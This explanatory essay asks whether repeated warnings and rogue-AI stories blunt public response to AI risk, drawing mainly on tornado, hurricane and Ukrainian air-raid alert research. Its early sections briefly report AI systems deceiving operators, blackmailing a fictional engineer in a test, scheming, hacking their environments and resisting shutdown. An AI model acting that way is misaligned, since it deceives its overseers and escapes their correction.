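# Alarm fatigue and familiar rogue-AI stories in warnings of catastrophic AI risk

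## The claim that people stop heeding warnings about AI

Some observers suspect that the public has heard so many stories and warnings about rogue artificial intelligence (AI) that it barely reacts when a real AI system deceives its operators or works around its safeguards. Playwrights and film-makers have told stories about AI escaping human control for about a century. Researchers have argued for a few decades that something like this could really happen, and the heads of leading AI companies have joined them since 2023. Social scientists have studied similar worries about storm sirens, hospital monitors and climate campaigns. *Warning fatigue* is the general term for any fall in people's response after repeated warnings, whatever the cause.

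### Basic terms

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. For example, a terrorist group could use a capable AI system to design a biological weapon. Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *VET*, a framework for analysing public talk about AI, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) uses "existential" for outright extinction and "catastrophic" for harm to large numbers of people, often caused by people misusing the technology. The wider sense suits a study of warnings better because public debate rarely distinguishes the two. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026), "doom" covers several paths to catastrophe, from bad actors with powerful tools to systems that escape human control.

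*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals or acts in ways that its makers and users did not intend. The stock example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligent machine that destroys humanity so that it can use all of the planet's resources to make paperclips.

*Misalignment evidence* is behaviour observed in real AI systems, in tests or in use, that shows misalignment. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours that developers have already seen. He also lists a less dramatic behaviour, cheating, in which a model hacks its software environment instead of doing the task.

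The *rogue-AI trope* is the stock story in which a machine becomes hostile or self-willed and turns on humanity. In *The Terminator* (1984), for example, a military computer network starts a nuclear war to wipe out the human race. Unlike that network, Bostrom's paperclip machine has no ill will toward anyone, but the two can look alike from the outside because a misaligned system may also deceive people or resist shutdown. *Trope saturation* is the supposed state in which the story has become so familiar that people dismiss or ignore real evidence that resembles it.

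### The warnings so far

Stories of robot uprisings came before the warnings about AI. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a sceptical essay on technological doom in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor dates the stories to the 1920 play *R.U.R.* He traces the most influential of today's organised campaigners to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default exterminate humanity as it pursued its own goals. The usual argument for this danger, which Amodei says is at least 20 years old, is that power helps with almost any goal. A system that learns to achieve many different goals may therefore learn to seek power in general. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made such thought experiments famous.

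Those early warnings mostly circulated among specialists. The wider public learned about the subject after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In spring 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development and eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger.

The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a "global priority", along with other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press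 Release* (2023) noted that the leaders of Meta had not signed. The organisers seem to have thought at the time that extinction was discussed too little. The statement's preamble, which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that experts could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion".

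They got the discussion they wanted, but with a somewhat different emphasis. According to Morris, some signatories may have wanted only to signal that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, while headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. As years pass without extinction, the signatories can seem to have been wrong, even if hardly any of them predicted it would happen soon.

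In May 2024 two senior OpenAI researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned amid disputes over safety. According to Amodei, after the worry of 2023 and 2024, many political decisions were driven by the opportunities of AI rather than its risks. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares warned again in 2025 with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The warnings of 2026 include Amodei's essay, a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing development, and the September resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, whose post drew over 100 million views. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements from the leading companies since 2023.

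### The claim as an argument

Set out step by step, the claim looks like this:

- **Premise 1.** Audiences have met very many AI warnings and rogue-AI stories.
- **Premise 2.** Such repetition lowers their response.
- **Premise 3.** Audiences class real misalignment evidence with those stories and warnings.
- **Conclusion.** Real misalignment evidence gets less attention than it deserves.

Few people would deny that there are many such warnings and stories, but how many reach a given person is less certain. Lichtenberg points out that the extinction claim circulated for years among AI researchers, online forums and a few famous figures, and stayed largely absent from the US Senate. A voter in 2026 may know *The Terminator* well but have encountered the researchers' argument only once or twice. If so, only the film plot has grown stale for that voter, and studies of people who hear the same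 official siren every month would apply only loosely.

The argument depends more than it seems to on premise 3, about how people classify the evidence. Somebody who reads that a model blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test might think of a film, but might equally think of a software fault or a corporate scandal. A reader who thinks of a fault or a scandal could be sick of talk about doom and still take the report seriously. Without premise 3, the argument shows only that people tire of warnings, which is a problem for campaigners but not necessarily for anyone else.

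People also disagree about how much response the warnings deserve, and anyone who thinks them overblown will see a falling response as good sense. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings" in which companies and commentators use frightening stories to win an audience. Landau-Taylor treats AI as the latest in a long series of predicted apocalypses that includes global irradiation, mass starvation in the 1970s and the exhaustion of the world's minerals. He argues that people give an apocalypse about twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest, without anyone having refuted the core case.

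His twenty or thirty years is a rule of thumb based on a handful of cases he picked himself, not on measurements of public interest. Even if it is right, we should expect little fatigue so far, because most people wouldn't give up on a fear that became popular with ChatGPT until the 2040s. He also doesn't conclude that AI must be safe because earlier prophecies failed. He grants that the failure of the popular versions may have little bearing on the abstract case, and he wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. A worried researcher could agree with all of that but would disagree with him about how good the technical case is, a question that can't be answered by studying audience fatigue.

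### Why repetition might lower response

Premise 2 combines several claims. For *Warning Fatigue*, a doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires, Brenda Mackie (2013) interviewed and surveyed people in fire-prone areas, where warnings come every year but a major disaster comes perhaps once every ten or twenty years. She divided warning fatigue into five components: trust and credibility, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness.

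She also recalls that the "cry wolf" fable has two versions. In the familiar one, the boy is a trickster. In the other, he sees a wolf each time, but the villagers make so much noise coming up the hill that it runs off before they arrive, and they decide he made it up. In both versions, the villagers eventually stop coming. Advice to stop lying would help only the trickster, because the honest boy needs a way to show people the wolf's tracks.

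For AI the plausible causes come to five, and each leaves a different trace.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (the *cry wolf effect*): earlier warnings proved false | Response drops after failed predictions and recovers after accurate ones | Predict less, state the uncertainty, own up to misses |
| Sheer frequency (*alarm fatigue*): alarms come too often, even if they are accurate | Response drops as the number of alarms grows, and a quiet spell restores it | Issue fewer alarms and rank them by urgency |
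| Weariness of a message (*message fatigue*): people have heard the same thing too many times | People tune out or resist the old appeal but still listen to new facts | Change the content or the angle |
| Fear without *efficacy*, the belief that one can do something and that it would help | People stay worried, yet avoid the subject or do nothing | Offer a step that is feasible and worth taking |
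| Distrust of the source | The same evidence persuades when somebody else presents it | Use independent messengers and open up the data |

The remedies can interfere with each other. An AI company that publishes every odd thing its models do in testing may earn trust, but it also adds to the number of alarms. A campaigner who goes quiet for a year gives a weary public some rest, but does nothing to change the minds of people who believe the whole subject is a marketing ploy.

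Wrongly diagnosing warning fatigue can also do harm. Mackie found that emergency managers commonly take warning fatigue for granted, although some disaster researchers class it as a myth. Managers who fear it may be tempted to delay a warning or play down how bad the disaster could be. If people are not in fact fatigued, this leaves them less prepared without any benefit.

Mackie's own results make it harder to believe that each further warning simply adds to people's fatigue. Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires*, which summarises her thesis, reports that fatigue did reduce attention to warnings and changed how people thought about their risk. But fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then declined. Mackie's explanation is that media talk about fires over the winter had tired people before the official warnings began. She inferred this from the direction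 of the change and from what participants told her, so it remains a conjecture. It closely resembles the idea that films and headlines have left people too weary to pay attention to real evidence about AI.

Mackie also distinguishes rapid-onset disasters, where the time, place and size of the threat are fairly certain, from "prolonged lead-time" disasters, which people hear about months or years ahead without knowing when, where or how badly they will strike. The earlier research that found no effect of warning fatigue on risk perception studied rapid-onset disasters. Catastrophic AI risk is an extreme case of the prolonged kind, so the reassuring findings from tornado studies may not apply to it.

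### Attention, belief, concern and action

"Response" can also mean noticing a warning (attention), accepting that it is true or probable (belief), worrying about it (concern), or doing something about it (action). Researchers on disaster warnings have long treated these as separate steps. UCAR's *Social Context*, a training lesson that draws on a 1990 synthesis by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, lists the steps in order as hearing the warning, understanding it, believing it, working out whether it applies personally, and deciding what to do. Many people also check with friends or relatives. The US National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) calls this searching and conferring "milling" and reports that it occurs with every kind of hazard, so a delay before people act is normal and not a sign of fatigue.

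A warning can fail at any of these steps. AI warnings are already difficult to understand. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash. Deciding to act, the last step, is even harder. UCAR notes that this decision depends largely on whether the person can feasibly do what the warning recommends. A family can respond to a tornado warning by going to the cellar, but the extinction statement asked for a "global priority", which a family cannot set.

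People can also pay less attention to a risk without worrying less about it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Matthew Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to the virus, they paid less to climate change, but their worry about climate change did not fall. Someone who counted only tweets and news stories would have wrongly concluded that climate fatigue had set in.

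Writers who seem to share one complaint about AI warnings are describing different problems. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a loss of attention: "we just stopped talking about the end of the world." Landau-Taylor describes a slow loss of belief. Amodei thinks that off-putting language, reminiscent of religion or science fiction, provoked a backlash, which is a more active response than fatigue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Philip Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure to move people to act, saying that messages about extinction "have not produced sustained mobilization". It attributes this partly to people avoiding thoughts of death, misjudging exponential growth and finding nothing about themselves in the story. Those barriers would apply equally the first time someone heard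 a warning, so the lack of mobilisation is weak evidence of fatigue.

Polls from 2023 can make the US public look either alarmed or indifferent about AI, depending on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, in which 70% agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement. In April, the research group Rethink Priorities had polled 2,444 US adults and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 4% picked it as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. But 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

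Fatigue would be a fall in worry, which takes at least two measurements to detect. The 72% comes from a poll Rethink Priorities took five months after ChatGPT launched, before the extinction statement appeared, so it shows that worry was low at the outset, not that it had declined. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025, most still worried only a little or less, but worry had been rising since 2023.

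## False alarms and the cry wolf effect

The oldest explanation for warning fatigue, from the fable of the boy who cried wolf, is that people stop responding because earlier warnings proved false. Weather forecasters have worried about this for decades. They keep records of which warnings came true, so researchers can compare places with many false alarms to places with few. Nobody keeps such a record for AI, and people do not agree on what would count as a false alarm, so the best evidence comes from storm warnings.

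### Counting false alarms

A forecaster either warns or stays silent, and the event either happens or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that prove false:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

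*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that the false alarm ratio for tornado warnings in the United States is about 75%, and that the National Weather Service warns of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes. So out of every 100 warnings, about 25 are correct and 75 are false alarms, while roughly 11 more tornadoes arrive without any warning. Calm days on which the service correctly issues no warning do not affect the ratio.

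Officially, a tornado warning counts as false if no tornado occurs, if nobody can confirm one, or if one occurs outside the stated area or period. A warning is therefore false if the tornado touches down just beyond the boundary, though people who saw it might disagree.

A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. According to Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, the National Weather Service said in 2010 that it was trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make communities complacent. The proportion of warnings that are false alarms has fallen since 2012, but forecasters also detect a smaller share of tornadoes, and people get less time to prepare.

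Research on the cry wolf effect usually starts from *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. Most early field studies that followed found little sign of the effect.

### Hurricane and tornado studies

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 residents at the entrances of large shops in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach. Dow reported in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, whereas fewer should have left for Fran if the first needless evacuation had made people cynical. About three-quarters made the same choice both times.

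The interviewers also asked whether people would leave for the next hurricane. Nearly half said it would depend, and 21% said no. Most of those who said no believed their home was safe, or at least safer than anywhere else. Only a few complained that leaders had cried wolf.

Fran was the stronger storm, which may have hidden a small cry wolf effect, and a single needless evacuation is a mild test of the effect. In the interviews, more than twice as many people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source as named the governor's office. Among those whose decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders. Dow concluded that the needless evacuations had barely affected whether people left, but that officials had lost credibility. Since all the interviews took place after both storms, officials may have had little credibility even before them.

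Studies of tornado casualties point the other way. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios, controlling for tornado strength, length of advance warning and other influences. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. They estimated that the national fall in false alarms over the period had reduced deaths by 4–11%. False alarms and the length of advance warning mattered about equally, so the weather service could not save lives simply by trading one kind of error for the other.

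These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter never observed anyone ignoring a warning. They inferred it from who was hurt.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews with households, each within about a month of one of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. They found that residents of counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, and estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of doing so.

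Yet people had little idea what share of warnings were false. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of those areas more than half of all warnings were false. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the true share did not predict people's ratings, but people who trusted their local forecasters still thought false alarms were rarer.

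So residents seem to have reacted to a ratio they could not report. This is possible, because people can lose the habit of going to the cellar without keeping count of false alarms. But some other difference between the counties that correlates with the ratio may explain their behavior. Only 11% of the households in the sample gave an interview, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

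Lim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the southeastern states, where most US tornado deaths occur, and didn't find it. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys with about 4,160 residents and matched each person's postcode to the county's warnings over the previous five years. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the true figure was about 87%. Neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a warning.

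Oddly, people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

Respondents also said that a false alarm mostly left them relieved and grateful, and that it made them no angrier than the warning itself had. About 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, but this figure deserves some suspicion because agreeing is the responsible answer. More telling, 38% admitted they would second-guess future warnings.

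### Why the results conflict

The field studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A change in behavior too small for a survey to detect could still appear in casualty records. Suppose that 90% of people take shelter in one area and 88% in another. A survey of several hundred people could not reliably detect the difference, but the share of people without shelter is a fifth higher in the second area, and the death rate might be higher by about as much. Telephone surveys also leave out people who died in the tornado.

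Casualty records can also mislead, because areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The Southeast, for instance, has many mobile homes as well as many brief, weak tornadoes that are hard to forecast. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

Another problem with surveys is that the official false alarm ratio may not match what people have experienced. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys each had about 13 tornado warnings in five years. A resident who gets two or three a year would need to keep a careful tally to know whether 75% or 90% of them were false. The weather service has no routine way of telling the public that a warning proved false, or why.

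People also disagree about what "false alarm" means. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define it, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, ranging from a spotter's honest mistake to a lie. About 7% described a siren test or malfunction, and 2% said there is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. Someone who thinks the warnings were reasonable can therefore experience many official false alarms without blaming the forecaster.

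Conversely, a warning that was officially a hit can feel false to most of the people who received it. The weather service office that covers Kerr County, Texas, issued more than a dozen flash flood warnings in the two months before the deadly floods of July 2025, according to The Independent. Such warnings often cover broad areas. The water researcher Upmanu Lall suggested that people who receive several and see no danger may assume they were false alarms.

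Even studies of people's own impressions disagree. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought the warning service made errors trusted it less, and that people who trusted it less had weaker intentions to respond. A 2017 survey by Jauernic and van den Broeke likewise found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter. Lim and colleagues found the opposite two years later.

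Frequent false alarms probably make some people somewhat less likely to act, which can lead to deaths when the danger is great. There is much less evidence that the public as a whole stops listening. In the Southeast, nearly nine in ten warnings were false, yet most people still thought the warnings were fairly accurate. These findings give at best modest support to the claim that repeated AI warnings make people respond less.

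### When a false alarm is worth the cost

Whether people *should* respond less after false alarms depends on what is at stake. Forecasters often use a simple rule to work this out. Suppose that protecting yourself costs C, whether or not the event happens, and that protection would prevent a loss L if it does. If the event has probability p, doing nothing loses p × L on average. Protection is worth its cost when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

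p > C / L

With a false alarm ratio of 75%, a tornado warning has a 0.25 chance of being right. Suppose sheltering takes 1 unit of trouble (C) and the avoidable loss is 20 units (L). Sheltering is the right choice because 0.25 is well above C / L, which is 0.05. Over 100 warnings, always sheltering takes 100 units of trouble, compared with a loss of 25 × 20 = 500 units from never sheltering. Sheltering stays worthwhile until 95% of the warnings are false.

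A family can therefore expect each warning to be a false alarm and still be right to go down to the cellar every time. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet applies the same arithmetic to the fable: if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip, it is worth answering up to 99 false alarms to stop one wolf. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is improbable can favour precautions without contradiction, if the precautions would work.

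That condition is part of the rule, because L counts only the loss that protection would prevent. If nothing people could do would help, L is zero and they lose nothing by ignoring the warning, however likely the disaster is. C matters just as much. Going to the cellar takes a few minutes, but leaving the coast can mean losing wages and sitting in traffic, and Hilton Head has only one road out. If C were 40% of L for an evacuation, a family facing the same 75% false alarm ratio would do better to stay.

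For a household, the relevant probability is the chance that the tornado hits its own house. This is far below 0.25, because a tornado can strike the warned area without coming near that house. Sheltering can still make sense because the loss may be somebody's life.

Under this rule, if C / L is 0.05, forecasters should warn of an event with a 6% chance of happening, even though 94% of such warnings will prove false. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) added the assumption that people comply less as false alarms increase. A forecaster may then do more good by warning only when the chance is higher. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study that models flood warnings, cites Roulston and Smith and argues that only a cry wolf effect can justify the thresholds that real warning systems use. If so, forecasters are already withholding some worthwhile warnings to guard against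 an effect that field researchers have had trouble finding.

### Experiments with roads and seasons

In a laboratory, researchers can set the number of false alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had 388 students play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

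Most of the students also received advice from a computer program, which recommended salt once the chance of freezing reached a threshold that LeClerc varied between groups. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights, and his counts are enough to calculate what each version of the advice was worth.

| Chance of freezing that triggered the advice | Times the program advised salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Misses | Cost of always following the advice |
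|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

The program with the fewest false alarms gave the most expensive advice, because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

LeClerc measured compliance by comparing these students with others who saw only the temperature forecast. A score of 1.00 meant that the advice had made no difference. Students whose program used the 20% level scored 1.11. Raising the level to 30% removed 11 false alarms but left the score practically unchanged at 1.10. When he instead kept the 20% level and showed students the chance of freezing beside the advice, the score rose to 1.20 and their decisions improved. In the journal version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) also concluded that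 slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to compliance, but adding a probability did.

Trust followed a different pattern from compliance. It was lowest in the group with the most false alarms and highest in the group with the fewest, although the difference was under half a point on a six-point scale. Yet the group with the fewest false alarms scored only 1.00 for compliance, no better than if they had received no advice. A forecaster who rarely issues warnings may therefore be trusted without helping people make better decisions.

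LeClerc tested only a narrow range of false alarm rates, with more than half of the program's recommendations false in every group. Lowering the rate from 64% to 60% is a small improvement, and students might have noticed a drop to 20%.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested a wider gap. They recruited 2,000 UK residents for an online game of ten seasons. In each season, players had 500 points, saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, and stated the most they would pay for protection. Players without protection lost all 500 points if the season was extreme. Forecasts of 60% or more came with a warning.

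For nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts, a second saw forecasts that often overstated the risk, and a third saw forecasts that often understated it. About a quarter of the warnings were false in the accurate group, compared with 58% in the group whose forecasts overstated the risk. In the tenth season, every group saw an accurate forecast.

Players who received a warning in that last season offered an average of 330 points if their earlier forecasts had been accurate, and 305 if they had received many false alarms. More than doubling the false alarm ratio had cut the average offer by about 8%. This cry wolf effect was small, and the chance stated in the forecast affected offers more.

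The effect also lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offers about as much as false alarms in the last three. If the same holds outside the game, a forecaster who starts with false alarms can't count on a few good seasons to undo their effect.

Misses had the opposite effect. Players who had seen many extreme seasons arrive without a warning later offered more points than the accurate group, both when the last forecast carried a warning (349 against 330) and when it did not (202 against 170). These misses seem to have made them more careful in general.

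### Sensible and mistaken discounting

People can reasonably trust a source less after it has often been wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019) built a mathematical model of a person who is ordered to leave a building and knows that the order could be a drill or a response to a false bomb threat. The person revises their estimate of the chance of real danger, then decides whether to leave. After enough false alarms, staying can be the reasonable choice. The model also supports announcing drills in advance, presumably because people who know that an alarm is a drill have no reason to trust the next one less.

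By this standard, the British players discounted the warnings too little. In the group with many false alarms, only about 42% of the warnings had come true. A player relying on that experience alone, and neither cautious nor fond of gambling, would have valued protection against losing 500 points at about 210. The players offered 305. In the accurate group, where about 75% of warnings had come true, the same calculation gives about 370 points, and the players offered 330. The gap between the groups should therefore have been about 160 points, but it was only 25. Players probably still gave some credit to the percentage on the screen, and many people are cautious with money.

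Discounting warnings becomes a mistake when people decide how to respond based on the false alarm ratio alone, without considering the stakes. The family in the tornado example should think the next warning is probably false, and its only mistake would be to stay upstairs for that reason.

People can also read too much into a run of false alarms. If each tornado warning has a one in ten chance of being right, twelve in a row will still be false more than a quarter of the time. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. Residents there might conclude that the warnings are worthless, even if each one had a one in ten chance of being right, which is twice what the family needs to justify going to the cellar.

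People can also check whether a warning is real before deciding to obey or ignore it. In Carnation, an American town whose emergency siren had gone off by mistake several times, a resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would feel a rush of panic but wait to find out whether it was real. Waiting makes sense if the danger leaves her time to check, but otherwise the delay could kill her.

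Treating a false alarm as proof that the forecaster lied or blundered is a different mistake. An honest forecaster who warns whenever the chance is 25% will see three out of four warnings come to nothing. A plain "tornado warning" doesn't state the chance, so a listener who hears it as a promise will feel deceived. Stating the chance makes it clear that the event may not happen, which may be partly why the percentages helped LeClerc's students. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) similarly advises agencies to reduce scepticism by being transparent. But Bolton and Katok's *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (2018) notes that although people generally decide better when they know the probabilities, they still don't decide as well as the information would allow.

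## Alarm fatigue when the alarms are true

People can stop responding to an alarm that has never misled them. Someone who moves into a house beside a railway soon stops noticing the trains, but still knows to stay off the track. Psychologists call it *habituation* when a response to a repeated stimulus fades for some reason other than tired senses or muscles. According to the review *Habituation to pain*, researchers first described habituation in 1887.

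*Learning in Plants*, a review of research on the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists the usual features of habituation. A response fades faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and responses to similar stimuli fade too. The response recovers after a long enough pause. A strong, unfamiliar stimulus can restore it at once, although this works less well each time. A plant presumably has no beliefs about whether the next touch is dangerous, so a response can fade without any change of belief.

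In people, habituation and distrust can look the same, but *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021), a paper on emergency messages to American phones, treats them as separate problems. People who distrust the alerts may switch them off, whereas those who are used to them may dismiss one without reading it, and so without judging whether it is true.

One way to tell alarm fatigue from the cry wolf effect is to compare places where alarms have mostly been accurate with places where they have not. If false alarms cause people to respond less, people who get accurate alarms should keep responding. If their response falls just as far, false alarms cannot be the whole cause. Tornado warnings are a poor test because most of them are false almost everywhere.

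### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia invaded in February 2022, the Ukrainian government helped develop a phone app that warns people of air attacks on their region. Sirens and social media carry the same alerts. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) matched 3,256 of these alerts, from mid-March to September 2022, with location data from about 17 million phones, roughly 60% of those in the country.

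The researchers measured how far phones moved in each minute, from ten minutes before an alert to thirty minutes after it. People in a war move around for many reasons, so they would have learned little from comparing days with and without alerts. Movement was steady before the alert and jumped immediately afterwards, as people hurried to shelter. The jump was almost certainly a response to the alert, because civilians could hardly have guessed the exact minute it would sound.

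The jump was largest in the first four months and much smaller from July to September. Van Dijcke and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference other than fatigue.

Phones also record altitude. In March and April they moved downwards after an alert, as one would expect if their owners were going underground, but by late summer the average change in altitude was about zero. So the drop in movement did not simply reflect people switching to equally protective shelters closer to home.

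Others might have stayed at home and followed the "two-wall rule", keeping at least two walls between themselves and the outside. The researchers therefore looked separately at phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home, and at phones that were on the move, throughout the period around an alert. Their owners were probably not sheltering at home, but their response to alerts fell almost as much as everyone else's.

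False alarms were the third possibility. For each alert, the researchers calculated the share of alerts in that area that had proved false over the previous 14 days, then split the sample at the median. The response declined about as much in the half with more accurate recent alerts as in the other half. Using seven days or three instead made no difference.

Finally, they compared people by how much time their area had spent under alert in the previous three weeks. In March and April, heavily and lightly exposed people responded similarly. Later, heavily exposed people responded less than lightly exposed people, as expected from alarm fatigue. But the gap was small, and lightly exposed people also responded less over time, so recent alerts can explain only part of the decline.

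The study's false alarm check makes it unlikely that local differences in accuracy drove the decline, but it cannot rule out that residents of areas with accurate alerts learned that an alert rarely means danger to *them*. Like the Texas flood warnings, an air-raid alert can be officially correct and still seem false to most of the people who hear it. Frontliner's *Getting used to war* (2026) reports that Ukrainians have grown accustomed to alarms that end without explosions nearby.

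### Casualties avoided and lost

Van Dijcke and colleagues then estimated that the alerts had prevented 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 45% of the number that actually occurred. In the early months, there were fewer casualties when people moved more after an alert, and the researchers used this relationship to calculate how many there would have been if nobody had moved. If people would have taken some shelter even without alerts, as much as they did in the last period, the estimate drops to 1,269, or 35%.

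These percentages compare the casualties avoided with the casualties that still happened. The casualties avoided were about 26–31% of all those there would have been without alerts.

If people had kept responding to alerts as they did at first, a further 8–15% of the recorded casualties might have been avoided. But even on the least favourable combination of these figures, the alerts prevented more than twice as many casualties as fatigue caused. Anyone who concludes from this study that Ukraine should have sounded far fewer alerts would need to show that the remaining alerts would have worked much better.

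The response could also recover. Around dates such as Independence Day, the government added nationwide warnings based on credible intelligence about Russian plans. On those days people responded about 50% more strongly than they did to similar alerts in the same period, even though responses were weakening overall. "It does not seem like the fatigue is unavoidable," Van Dijcke said in University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine*. The unfamiliar message may have revived a faded response, as in the laboratory. But it also gave people good reason to believe the day was unusually dangerous, and researchers cannot separate these two effects using the phone data.

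### Ukraine after 2022

*Beyond the Frontline* (2025), a report by the Folke Bernadotte Academy, a Swedish government agency, presents a December 2024 survey of 3,096 Ukrainian adults. Respondents rated missile and drone strikes the most serious of several dozen dangers, at 4.4 out of 5. More than 60% said the alert system had made them safer, and about 64% regularly followed news of possible strikes. But only 11% of men and 13% of women regularly went to a shelter or took cover during alerts.

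People still feared the strikes and valued the alerts, but most no longer went to a shelter. This looks like habituation without loss of belief. However, 43% said they stayed at home and used the two-wall rule, and 69% said their area had too few shelters or none, so some of the people who didn't go to a shelter had never had a good one available.

In *Why most Kyiv residents don't go to bomb shelters*, Kyiv readers of the Ukrainian outlet Texty described shelters that were locked, filthy, or more than ten minutes' walk away. By a very rough estimate, 5% of residents went to one during an alert. One man said that 20–30% of the residents in his building began using its basement after it was renovated with water, toilets and ventilation. If he is right, much of what looked like alarm fatigue there was a reasonable response to the basement's poor condition.

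Frequent alerts are also harder to obey. Meduza's *Russia’s air attacks are disrupting daily life across Ukraine* (2026) reports that sirens in Kharkiv sound about ten times a day and that residents have grown used to ignoring them unless a strike is close. The median alert in 2022 lasted about an hour. At that length, a Kharkiv resident who always took shelter would spend about ten hours a day there and could hardly hold a job, however much they trusted the siren.

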